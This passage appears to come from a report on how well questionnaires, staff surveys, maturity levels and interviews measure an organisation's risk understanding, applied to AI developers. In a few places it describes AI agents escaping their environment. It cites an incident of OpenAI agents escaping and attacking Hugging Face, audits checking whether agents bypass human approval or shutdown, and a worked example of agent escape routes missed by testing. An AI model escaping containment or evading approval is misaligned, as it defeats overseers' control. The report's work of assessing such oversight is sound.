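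A later analysis measured how thoroughly companies use a control, not just whether they have it. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25-point increase in the share of laptops and workstations with attack-detection software was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If those reductions compound, covering all computers rather than none would correspond to a chance about a third lower. Companies whose MFA resists phishing had a 9% lower chance than those with ordinary MFA, and companies that rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) covers the same research on thousands of organisations and reports that how well companies implement their controls now matters more than whether they have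 them. A yes-or-no question about detection software would miss most of the difference in how well companies implement it.

So the questions worth asking are specific and technical, with answers that the respondent has to look up in records an assessor could check. Examples are what share of computers the software covers and how many flaws stayed open past the deadline last year. Questions about whether a policy exists are much less useful, though this judgement rests more on reasoning than on data. None of Marsh McLennan's ten strongest questions was about having a written policy, but it had deliberately limited its study to areas such as MFA, patching and staff training, so policy questions had little chance of making the top ten.

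Some useful evidence doesn't depend on an organisation's answers. Gandal and colleagues cite Liu and others (2015), who used signs visible from outside, such as misconfigured networks and spam sent from an organisation's computers, to predict which organisations would later report a breach. Companies now sell security ratings built on similar data. The equivalent for AI would be testing a developer's released models, which would provide little evidence about models the developer only uses internally.

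### Questionnaires for AI suppliers

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the CAIQ, has extended it to AI. The current version came out in June 2026 and has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The questions cover 247 controls in 18 areas, including a new area on protecting models from theft and tampering. They are intended for companies that train models, among others.

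The sample question in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" It is specific and an assessor could check it, but it has almost no technical content. A compliance department can answer yes by scheduling a meeting, and nobody asks whether the last review changed anything. The form also has a section where respondents justify their answers and provide evidence, which could be far more informative than the answers themselves if someone who understands the subject reads it.

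Many of the underlying controls also concern paperwork. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeatedly tells the developer to "establish, document, approve, communicate" a policy. Its instructions to auditors are much better, because they include checks that a developer could not satisfy with a well-written policy alone. For secure development, auditors compare the developer's list of models with its training logs, which makes it harder to leave an embarrassing model off the list. They then pick a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave, before release. Auditors also check whether security measurements influence decisions to release or withdraw a model.

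The gap between what a questionnaire asks and what an audit would check is widest for AI agents. The control for agents reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." OpenAI could have reported doing this before its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. It would have been more useful to ask when someone last tried to break out of the test environment and how far they got.

Suppliers can publish their answers without an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* has two levels for AI services. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and Level 2 adds outside assurance, such as a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A supplier at Level 1 can also earn a badge by running its answers through Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a large language model to check their quality (Knowles, 2025, *Cloud Security Alliance launches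 Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*). The tool may catch vague or incomplete answers, but it could not have detected that MFA protected only a firewall. The answers it grades may also have been written by a language model.

Outside certification is better than a questionnaire, but the evidence from ordinary security is not especially encouraging. Gandal and colleagues cite a study by Toftegaard (2022), which found that ISO 27001, the information security standard, had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

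Anthropic posted an ISO 42001 certificate to the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows that OpenAI posted a self-assessment on the general cloud questionnaire, last updated in June 2025. Those answers might help a business customer who wants to know how OpenAI protects its data, but they were not designed to show whether OpenAI understands what its models could do.

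The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges part of the problem in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), which describes many existing controls as "too abstract to validate" and too static to capture how an AI system behaves while running. It plans to add controls that an assessor can test, for example by checking whether an agent can bypass a required human approval or whether a shutdown mechanism works under pressure. The project's own page, CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, schedules pilot audits for 2027 and completion for December of that year. The pilots could show that assessors can check the new controls, but not that the controls prevent catastrophes.

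## Do self-reported safety practices and staff surveys predict harm?

Hospitals allow a stricter test of self-reported safety than computer security does, because they record patient deaths, while a company may never notice a break-in. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals, asks them to fill in a form reporting which recommended safety practices they have adopted.

### Hospital scores and hospital deaths

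In 2009 Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared hospitals' answers to Leapfrog's 2006 survey with their death rates. According to HealthDay's *Safe Practice Scores Do Not Add Up to Fewer Patient Deaths*, they analysed 1,722,064 stays at 155 of the 1,075 hospitals that had completed the survey. They divided the hospitals into four groups by score and calculated the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for patients' risk of dying. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%. The p-value for a trend was 0.99, which means that if scores and deaths were unrelated, chance alone would produce a stronger trend 99% of the time. Leapfrog later cut the survey to 13 practices, and scores on the shorter version were not associated with deaths either, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009).

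The study covered 155 hospitals, enough to make its null result informative. By the formula applied earlier to nine AI developers, a correlation of zero in a sample that size has a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.16. So the study could have missed a weak relationship between scores and deaths, but probably not a strong one.

Leapfrog responded by pointing to the study's limitations and calling for more research, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine. The Society noted that the study used existing records and covered only 14% of the hospitals that had reported scores. Those hospitals may not have been typical. Deaths are also a crude measure of safety, since most patients who die in hospital would have died however well staff followed safety practices.

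Adams Dudley, one of Kernisan's co-authors, defended Leapfrog in a comment on HealthBlawg (2009). He said that the safe practices were only one of four parts of Leapfrog's survey, and that another study had found that the other three did correlate with deaths. Those three covered computerised prescribing, specialist doctors in intensive care, and whether a hospital had enough experience of certain high-risk operations. These are concrete facts about a hospital, and it is hard to get even partway to a prescribing system just by writing a policy. Hospital managers complained that the safe-practice questions were too vague.

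The death rates don't show why the score failed, though the reason makes no difference to a patient choosing a hospital. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, others may have had good procedures that staff ignored, and some of the practices may not save many lives.

### When admitting a weakness lowers the grade

*Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) used outcomes closer to what the practices are meant to prevent. It compared 2013 scores from 1,089 hospitals with infections from catheters and from tubes in large veins, and with penalties from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, for readmissions and for harm to patients in hospital. None of the eight practice scores was associated with either kind of infection. One score, for giving staff feedback on safety, was associated with 14% lower odds of a penalty for harm. But eight scores and four outcomes make 32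 comparisons, and at the usual threshold one or two should look significant by chance.

The scores could barely distinguish good hospitals from bad ones because, on seven of the eight practices, more than half the hospitals gave themselves full marks. Full marks did not require much, as the University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* explains. For example, the hand-washing measure recorded whether a hospital had a hand-washing protocol, not how often anyone washed their hands.

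Leapfrog combined these scores with public data to give each hospital a letter grade, and the self-reported part made up nearly a quarter of the grade. The formula compared each hospital with the average. If the average is 95 out of 100, a hospital that claims 100 is 5 points ahead, while one that admits to 75 is 20 points behind. But if a hospital declined the survey, Leapfrog graded it on the public data alone.

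Smith and colleagues simulated how the letter grades of 1,080 hospitals that had declined to participate would have changed with different scores, keeping their infection rates the same. With a score as low as the bottom 1% of participants, 98% of the hospitals would have dropped at least one letter grade. With a score at the tenth percentile, 54% would have dropped, and with the highest score, 54% would have gone up.

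A hospital with gaps therefore did best by claiming to have none or by not answering. Withholding a result would normally count against a hospital, but Leapfrog's formula left unreported results out of the calculation, so only hospitals that admitted gaps were marked down. Leapfrog was about to change the formula when the study came out. A rater of AI developers could easily make the same mistake by giving a company credit for every yes and ignoring the questions it skipped.

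### Asking the people who do the work

A staff survey goes to many people instead of one official respondent. Researchers use "safety climate" to mean employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. "Safety culture" usually means the deeper beliefs and values behind those perceptions, but the questionnaires used to measure the two are much alike.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Across 13 samples covering 421 work groups and organisations, groups with better safety climates tended to have fewer accidents and injuries (a correlation of −0.39). For individuals the correlation was only −0.14. One worker's rating depends a lot on temperament and luck, which matter less in a group average.

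The correlation of −0.39 includes a correction for measurement error. Without the correction it was −0.34, which is the relevant figure for an assessor, who has to use the survey as it is. If climate and accidents both followed a bell curve, about 61% of groups with above-average climates would have fewer accidents than average, compared with 39% of the other groups. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is higher than the 1.19 for the easy question in the earlier example but much lower than the 4.7 for the hard question.

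The correlation between safety climate and accidents for groups was stronger when the accidents came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when workers reported them (−0.21), although the second figure comes from only two studies. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because unhappy workers both complain about the safety climate and remember more accidents.

Safety knowledge may not prevent accidents. In one result, workers' safety knowledge had a correlation of 0.61 with safe behaviour but only −0.11 with accidents, which is not distinguishable from zero. The accident figure comes from three studies with 461 people, and knowing how to handle chemicals safely is different from foreseeing how a new AI model could fail. Still, the result is a reason to check what an organisation does with its knowledge.

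### Which comes first, the survey or the accident?

Someone who has just seen a colleague break an arm will probably rate the company's safety lower. Yet many studies counted injuries from before the survey and then described the safety climate, as rated by staff, as predicting them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) analysed injuries before and after the survey separately. At the group level, past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the data do not show which influence is stronger, though both are probably real.

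Later reviews, such as *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019), call safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That seems fair for everyday injuries, if "predictor" can mean a modest effect that does not last. Beus and colleagues found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. A survey from two years ago may describe a company that has since changed its managers or equipment.

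Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. If underreporting is most common in companies with poor safety climates, those companies will look safer than they are, and the true relationship between safety climate and injuries is stronger than the measured one.

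An assessor who surveys an AI developer just after a public accident has the same problem with the order of events. If someone had surveyed OpenAI's staff in August 2026, the answers would presumably have reflected the Hugging Face attack, which everyone already knew about.

### Sixty-three nuclear plants

US nuclear power is a better comparison for AI than most workplaces, since the worst possible accidents are rare and engineers have to manage a technology that can fail in complicated ways. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. In the summer of 2010, the workers rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each site's average with its records for that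 year and the next. The table shows the correlations for eight of their eleven outcomes, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause, such as poor work control | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of oversight the regulator imposed | −0.23 | −0.30* |
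| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations across all eleven outcomes were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, so the survey results were related to how well the plants ran. But the individual correlations are imprecise. For shutdowns in 2011, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to −0.02.

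The 2011 results are also limited as evidence that the survey can forecast problems. A plant with problems in 2010 probably still had some of them in 2011, and the regulator already knew about many of them. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey improved on a prediction from the plant's own record. They also warn that one survey can't establish what causes what.

Some statements predicted outcomes much better than others. Workers gave statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these scores were unrelated to most of the outcomes. Almost everybody agrees with such a statement, so it has the same weakness as the easy question about testing models before release. Plants that scored well on statements about whether colleagues question things and promptly report problems had fewer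 complaints to the regulator in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). People seem to be more candid about their workplace than about themselves.

The same study's published variance figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual workers' overall scores came from differences between plants. The average score of about 46 workers, the typical number per site, had a reliability of 0.73, but the average of five would have had a reliability of only 0.23. A regulator who asks one randomly chosen employee about the company's culture will therefore mostly learn about that employee. Technical interviewers may do better with few respondents because they choose people who know the subject.

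There are other reasons to expect staff to give better answers than management. They see whether colleagues follow the procedures, anonymity makes honesty less risky, and a compliance writer can't easily script the answers of 46 people. Surveys can also reveal what leaders would be unlikely to volunteer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants to let workers raise concerns freely, yet surveys of its own staff found an unacceptable share afraid of reprisals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017).

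However, none of these studies tested how well management's answers and staff's answers from the same organisations predicted the same outcomes. The hospital scores failed to predict deaths and infections, while the staff surveys predicted injuries and shutdowns, so part of the contrast could be due to the different outcomes measured. And if a regulator started to reward high scores, managers would have a reason to coach their staff.

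### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased from Transocean. Eleven people died. About a month earlier, the inspection company Lloyd's Register had surveyed the crew about safety at Transocean's request.

The survey's summary called safety management on the rig "relatively strong", according to Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* (2010). Workers felt able to take problems to their supervisors on the rig, but thought they had little influence higher up in the company. Fewer than half felt they could report, without reprisals, actions that led to a risky situation. The reviewers noted that this seemed to contradict their own view of trust on the rig, and attributed much of it to the company's strict treatment of dropped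 objects. One worker was "petrified of dropping anything from heights", for fear of losing the job. Transocean said press reports had taken the criticisms out of context.

Some of the crew also raised more serious concerns than dropped tools, saying that drilling took priority over planned maintenance (Urbina, 2010, *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*). A separate equipment assessment found that key parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not had a full inspection since 2000, although guidelines required one every three to five years. The complaint therefore had some basis, though this doesn't prove that overdue maintenance caused the disaster. Employees were also well placed to judge whether the company understood its risks, and many across the rigs and offices surveyed worried that crews and managers lacked the experience to know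 what problems to expect (*Transocean workers worried about safety*).

Lloyd's Register was to cover four rigs and the Houston headquarters, according to the same news story, and its findings about frustrated and worried workers concerned Transocean in general. Only one of those rigs exploded. British inspectors had found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" at Transocean's North Sea rigs the year before, according to SHP, a safety magazine. Together these findings were good grounds for a closer look at Transocean, but nobody could have used them to predict which rig would explode or when.

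The crew could not have reported most of the direct causes. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, a national commission found that the companies had not properly tested the cement at the bottom of the well and had wrongly judged that tests for problems had succeeded. It also found that nobody had told the crew about similar near misses on other rigs. Workers can't report a warning they never received, and staff who believe a test succeeded will say so in a survey. Transocean's survey also did not cover the other companies involved, such as BP, which designed the well.

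Official inquiries judged the culture more harshly than Lloyd's Register had. According to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011), the Coast Guard blamed Transocean's "poor safety culture", including inadequate training and alarms that the crew had bypassed. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had focused on personal safety, such as injury rates, and neglected process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Insurance Journal reported that a board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent safety record.

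### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* quotes a Transocean spokesperson saying that the Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that Transocean's bonuses did not depend enough on preventing major accidents.

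Large accidents can have causes "mostly unrelated" to those that workplace safety programmes target, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but cannot prevent a blowout caused by bad cement. Workers see enough cuts and falls to judge how well a company prevents them, but almost nobody on a rig has lived through a blowout. A strict rule about dropped objects may even reduce safety if it teaches people not to report mistakes.

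The nuclear results fit this distinction. The survey's questions were mostly about nuclear safety, and its results correlated better with shutdowns and inspection findings than with workplace accidents. What a survey predicts seems to depend on which danger its questions cover. But even in the nuclear study, the outcomes were all minor events, because none of the plants had a meltdown.

A staff survey at an AI developer would therefore need questions about its models, such as whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release, or whether colleagues report unexpected behavior by an agent. The answers could help show whether the company acts on what it knows, which is one of the four abilities that make up risk understanding. They would reveal much less about dangers that nobody there has thought of. The staff of Cedar, the invented developer that copied its rival's filter, could truthfully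 describe an open and careful company, and none of them would mention that the filter doesn't cover the web browser.

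## Do maturity levels measure competence?

Staff surveys collect people's opinions of their workplace, while maturity assessments rate its processes by level. The best-known levels originated in the US military's problems with software suppliers. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) reports that the Defense Department suffered delays, extra costs and poor performance in the 1980s because it had misjudged its contractors' ability to develop software. The department helped create the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1987 the institute introduced a formal method for evaluating contractors.

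Watts Humphrey drew on earlier experience at IBM to describe the five levels the method relied on. These levels developed into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software.

| Level | How the organisation works | Examples of what it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Results depend on "competent people and heroics" | Nothing |
| 2. Repeatable | It plans and tracks each project | Manage requirements, control versions of the software |
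| 3. Defined | All projects follow a standard process | Train staff, have colleagues review each other's work |
| 4. Managed | It measures its work well enough to predict results | Set and track numerical quality targets |
| 5. Optimizing | It keeps improving the process | Find and remove the causes of defects |

An organisation at level 1 can still have competent staff. Birch, the invented ten-person team that understands its model but cannot afford monitoring, might well be at level 1. Level 4 comes closest to risk understanding, because it requires an organisation to predict its own results.

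The scale also assumes that good organisations improve in this order, and the evidence for that is poor. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes a study of an early version of the levels. If the order were natural, companies would mostly have answered yes to questions about levels they had passed and no to questions about higher ones. They didn't, and the researchers called the order "arbitrary". Similarly, an older theory about stages of computer use, derived from the budgets of three firms in the 1970s, got into the textbooks before researchers tested it and mostly failed to confirm it.

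### How an appraisal produces a level

El Emam and Goldenson describe a typical one-week appraisal. On Monday the team analyses the organisation's answers to a questionnaire and interviews project leaders. On Tuesday it talks to groups of staff from different areas of work and drafts preliminary findings. The project leaders comment on the draft on Wednesday, the team rehearses its presentation on Thursday, and management hears the findings on Friday. The team also reads documents, and appraising a larger organisation can take more than two weeks.

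The team then turns its findings into a numbered level. The CMM groups its requirements into "key process areas", such as project planning. An organisation reaches level 3 only if it satisfies all six areas at level 2 and all seven at level 3. ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard that researchers tested in the 1990s under the name SPICE, instead gives each process its own level. Assessors rate up to nine attributes of the process, such as whether it meets deadlines or follows a standard definition, as fully, largely, partially or not achieved.

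Separate levels are more informative, but a buyer comparing suppliers may want a single number, and the way of combining the levels can decide who wins. Suppose an assessor rates five processes at two invented AI developers, Elm and Fir:

| Process | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff | 4 | 2 |
| Documenting models | 4 | 2 |
| Controlling access to models | 4 | 2 |
| Testing before release | 4 | 2 |
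| Monitoring AI agents in use | 1 | 2 |
| **Lowest score** | **1** | **2** |
| **Average** | **3.4** | **2** |

Elm is at level 1 under a lowest-score rule and at level 3 under a rounded average. It ranks below Fir under one rule and above it under the other, although neither company has changed. The lowest score makes more sense if the main danger is an agent escaping unnoticed, since excellent staff training won't make up for a lack of monitoring. The average is better for judging how much of its work a company does well.

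The lowest-score rule also requires very accurate ratings, because one mistaken fail is enough to lower a company's level. Suppose a company deserves level 3, but the appraisers have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each of the 13 areas. If the errors are independent, the company has a 49% chance of failing at least one area and missing level 3. Real appraisers discuss their findings with each other and with the company, which should catch some errors.

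The early evaluations relied on less evidence. Bollinger and McGowan (2009), in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, recall that 85 yes-or-no questions determined a maturity level that could bar a company from bidding for federal contracts. In their 1991 paper of the same title, they examined the statistical reliability of the grades and concluded that the grading was so flawed that the government should abandon it rather than modify it.

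Humphrey and his SEI colleague Curtis replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Comments on 'a critical look'* (Humphrey and Curtis, 1991), they argued that the critics had misunderstood how evaluators used the grades, because the SEI told evaluators not to base contract awards on the grading system under attack. That is a fair defence of the official method, but a supplier that wants a contract will care about its grade as long as it suspects that the buyer does.

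By 2009, Bollinger and McGowan had softened their view and accepted CMMI, the CMM's successor, as the best available list of "necessary, but not sufficient" constraints for truly important software systems. On that view, a low level is a reason to worry about a supplier, but a high level does not prove the supplier's competence.

### Do assessors give the same ratings?

Two assessors will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

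κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example from El Emam and Goldenson, two teams give the same rating 38.4% of the time, when chance alone would produce 27.3%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the teams achieved. Here it is (0.384 − 0.273)/(1 − 0.273), or only 0.15.

Real assessors did much better. *Benchmarking Kappa* used ratings of 70 process instances (usually one process in one project) from the SPICE trials. El Emam and Goldenson report that half the instances had a kappa above 0.62, a quarter were above 0.78, and the worst quarter were at 0.44 or below. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.62 means the assessors agree about 73% of the time. By a standard that medical researchers use for diagnoses, most of the ratings were at least reasonably consistent.

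But the assessors had sat in the same interviews and read the same documents, so the trials tested whether people interpret the same evidence in the same way, not whether separate teams would find the same evidence. El Emam and Goldenson explain that nobody ran the second test because it would have been expensive and because staff could have learned the right answers in the first round of interviews. The possibility that staff learn the answers is also a reason to doubt the results when a company has been assessed several times.

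The averages also hide some poor results. In an earlier study, *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, two assessors independently rated examples of 15 processes, and agreement on six fell below the researchers' minimum. Three of those six fell short because the company's own assessor consistently rated higher or lower than the outside one. An insider may favour the company, but may also know things that the outsider missed.

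When El Emam and colleagues asked experienced assessors what affects reliability, 24 out of 26 gave high importance to the lead assessor's experience and competence. Only three said the same about whether the assessors came from inside or outside the company. A separate study supported their view of experience, finding that inexperienced assessors' ratings could differ a lot from experienced ones'. But that study took place during a training course, so it may have compared beginners with experts rather than typical assessors with very good ones.

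Experts may not agree much without a detailed shared method. *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* found kappas of only 0.14 to 0.20 when 20 security experts rated a set of scenarios. Fourteen of the 20 tended to favour a particular rating. Using more than ten experts did not improve reliability, so recruiting a bigger panel won't solve the problem. The study suggests checking how well experts agree on simple practice problems before relying on their judgement. An assessor of AI developers could easily check agreement by having several interviewers grade the same recorded interview.

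### Do higher levels go with better software?

Many companies reported improving after they moved up the levels, but these reports are weak evidence. Companies rarely publicise failed improvement programmes, and those at low levels often have no records that would reveal a failure. Even impressive statistics can be based on unreliable data. One consultancy reported that clients at the top of its own seven-level scale had 90% fewer defects than those at the bottom. But it had asked staff to fill in missing data on their work from memory, and had estimated some companies' defects from those of similar companies.

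*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) had better data, on 30 software products from one large IT firm. The study measured quality by the number of defects found in the final stages of testing, relative to the product's size. It found that higher maturity went with better quality. Higher maturity also directly increased the amount of work, presumably because reviews and documents take time. But the firm then spent less time fixing mistakes, and this saving outweighed the extra work, so development took less time and effort overall.

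This is good evidence that the levels measure something useful. Counting defects is far more objective than asking managers how a project went, and the study explains how maturity could save money despite its costs. But the products all came from one division of one firm, which makes them easier to compare but gives little evidence about whether a level 3 company is better than a level 2 company with different staff and customers. Another study, of 15 projects within a single company, found relationships in the expected direction but no strong evidence that higher ratings went with better performance.

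The most detailed results comparing organisations come from the SPICE trials. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) compared assessors' ratings of three processes with six measures of each project's performance. The table shows the correlations for the software design process. Asterisks mark statistically significant results, and large organisations have more than 50 IT staff.

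| Project outcome | Large organisations (27 projects) | Small organisations (18 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting schedules | 0.68* | 0.45* |
| Staff morale | 0.55* | 0.12 |
| Satisfying requirements | 0.52* | 0.22 |
| Meeting budgets | 0.48* | 0.06 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.47* | 0.04 |
| Productivity | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The results for large organisations are very strong, but they are the most favourable part of the study. Only two of the 24 correlations for writing and testing code were significant, both in large organisations. El Emam and Birk suggest that the ratings may not suit small organisations, or that formal processes may help them less. Either explanation would be a problem for someone who wanted to rate a team like Birch's.

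The person who had commissioned the assessment usually reported how well the project was doing, in a questionnaire completed afterwards. Someone who had just learned that the design process scored well might have described the project more favourably. This probably doesn't explain all the results, because a generally favourable impression should also have raised the correlations for testing, which in large organisations were −0.16 with keeping to schedule and −0.05 with customer satisfaction. But the questionnaire makes the study weaker evidence of predictive validity, which requires a later outcome that is measured independently.

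El Emam and Birk's scoring method also shows how little a score can reveal about whether a process works. They rated each of five attributes from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved) and added up the ratings. The median total for the design process was 14. A process could score 14 by fully achieving its purpose, managing its deadlines and controlling the quality of its output, without any standard definition or properly planned resources. It could also score 14 by only partially achieving its purpose while largely achieving the four management attributes.

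The published research may be too favourable as well. El Emam and Birk warn that people with a stake in an assessment method may withhold studies that show it doesn't work. Goldenson, who co-wrote the review with El Emam, worked at the SEI. Still, several studies with different methods found better results at higher levels, and planning, reviews and version control very likely help people write software. Going from chaotic to organised probably matters more than going from very good to excellent, since the gains seem to shrink as maturity rises.

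### From self-assessed scores to certificates in defence

The US Defense Department later had to judge whether its contractors were keeping sensitive information safe, and it relied heavily on their own assessments against 110 security requirements from NIST. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most of the requirements it misses, so the score can go as low as −203. The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently implementing the required controls. That finding does not show whether their self-assessments were dishonest, careless or simply out of date.

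The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first version had five levels and rated both contractors' security controls and the maturity of their processes. In 2021 the department cut the levels to three and dropped the separate maturity requirements. Despite the name, assessors now mainly check whether particular controls are in place.

CMMC also combines the two scoring rules from the example of Elm and Fir. At level 2, a contractor with 88 of the 110 points can get a temporary certificate and has 180 days to fix the rest, but it must meet certain requirements first, however high its total. This is a sensible compromise because a company doesn't fail over a minor gap but can't make up for a critical one with good paperwork.

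CMMC began to appear in contracts in November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. Under the department's schedule, many contractors that handle sensitive information need certification from an outside assessor starting in November 2026. Comparing contractors' own scores with the assessors' findings would be a useful test of how accurate self-assessments are, especially if the department published the results for each requirement. The comparison would not show whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins.

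### What a level would mean for an AI developer

Maturity models for AI borrow much of this approach. In 2024 Ravit Dotan and co-authors published one based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the harms of AI. Evaluators score a company's activities on their robustness, their coverage and the diversity of the people who contribute to them. Scoring coverage separately is a good idea because it could expose a company like Elm, which does four things well and neglects the fifth. But evaluators can only score coverage of harms that someone has thought to include.

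ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Anthropic is certified to, has no maturity levels. An outside auditor decides whether a company's management system meets requirements such as having an AI policy, assessing risks, checking its own work and correcting failures. The company defines which activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company has a system for dealing with risks and uses it, at least when the auditor visits. Some organisations get certified without really changing how they work. The certificate isn't a judgement that the company has identified the right risks or that its models are safe.

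Both kinds of assessment would tell a buyer something useful about an AI developer's routine work, such as installing security updates, keeping records of training runs and making sure every model undergoes the required tests. People know what good work looks like in these tasks and usually find out fairly soon when something goes wrong, so the software evidence should apply reasonably well to them, particularly at the larger developers.

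A maturity level is much less relevant to dangers that nobody yet understands. El Emam and Goldenson explain that people build maturity models by finding an excellent organisation, writing down its practices and assuming that others will become excellent by copying them. Software firms could identify good performers from their defects, costs and deadlines. No AI developer has a long record of preventing catastrophes that would otherwise have happened, so we don't know whose practices to copy, and a maturity model for AI safety mostly records what experts currently think is sensible.

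Suppose there are ten ways for an AI agent to escape from a company's computers, and a developer's standard tests can reveal eight of them. If the developer runs the tests perfectly on five successive models, it will miss the same two escape routes every time. Another developer improvises its tests and has a 50% chance of finding each route on each model. It will miss five routes on a typical model, so it is worse at protecting any single release, but over five models it has a 97% chance of finding any particular route at least once. The best developer would run the standard tests on every model and also pay people to try things those tests don't cover.

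A repeatable process helps a developer discover risks by making results comparable across models. If a developer runs the same hacking test on every model and the success rate jumps from 10% to 60%, the change is probably in the model. A developer that changes the test each time couldn't tell whether the model or the test caused the jump. Somebody still has to notice the jump, work out what it means and have the authority to delay a release because of it.

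Assessors may learn more about competence from their detailed findings than from the maturity level. El Emam and Goldenson cite an early analysis of CMM assessments at 59 sites, more than half of which reported findings that did not fit any of the model's key process areas. The assessors had noticed problems that the model's designers had left out, and a buyer who saw only the level would not have learned about them. The SEI later revised the model partly as a result of these findings.

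The levels that come closest to measuring understanding seem to be the ones assessors examine least. In ISO/IEC 15504, levels 4 and 5 cover measuring a process, predicting its results and using them to improve it. In the SPICE trials, assessors left between 31% and 44% of the development processes unrated on these levels. El Emam and Birk assumed that these would have received the lowest rating, "not achieved". On that assumption, at least half of the projects assessed for each of the three processes had no quantitative management of it. A rating based on only the first three levels could therefore show that an AI developer tests every model in the same way, but not whether anyone there can predict the results.

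## When does an interview measure how well an organisation is run?

Nobody in the SPICE trials tested whether a second team, talking to different people, would reach the same rating. The economists behind the World Management Survey did, and they also compared their ratings with company accounts. Their project is the best evidence that a short interview can measure something real about an organisation. By 2021 it covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, *World Management Survey at 18*, 2021).

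*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) examines why some firms produce far more than others with similar workers and machines. In the summer of 2004, interviewers spoke to managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They rated each firm from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 18 practices, such as tracking production, setting targets and dealing with poor performers. To avoid any appearance of bias, the researchers took no money from the consultancy that had developed the rating tool and left its clients out of the study.

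Maturity assessments also rate processes from 1 to 5. The survey differs from them mainly in how the interviewers got their information and in what they and the managers did not know.

### How the interview works

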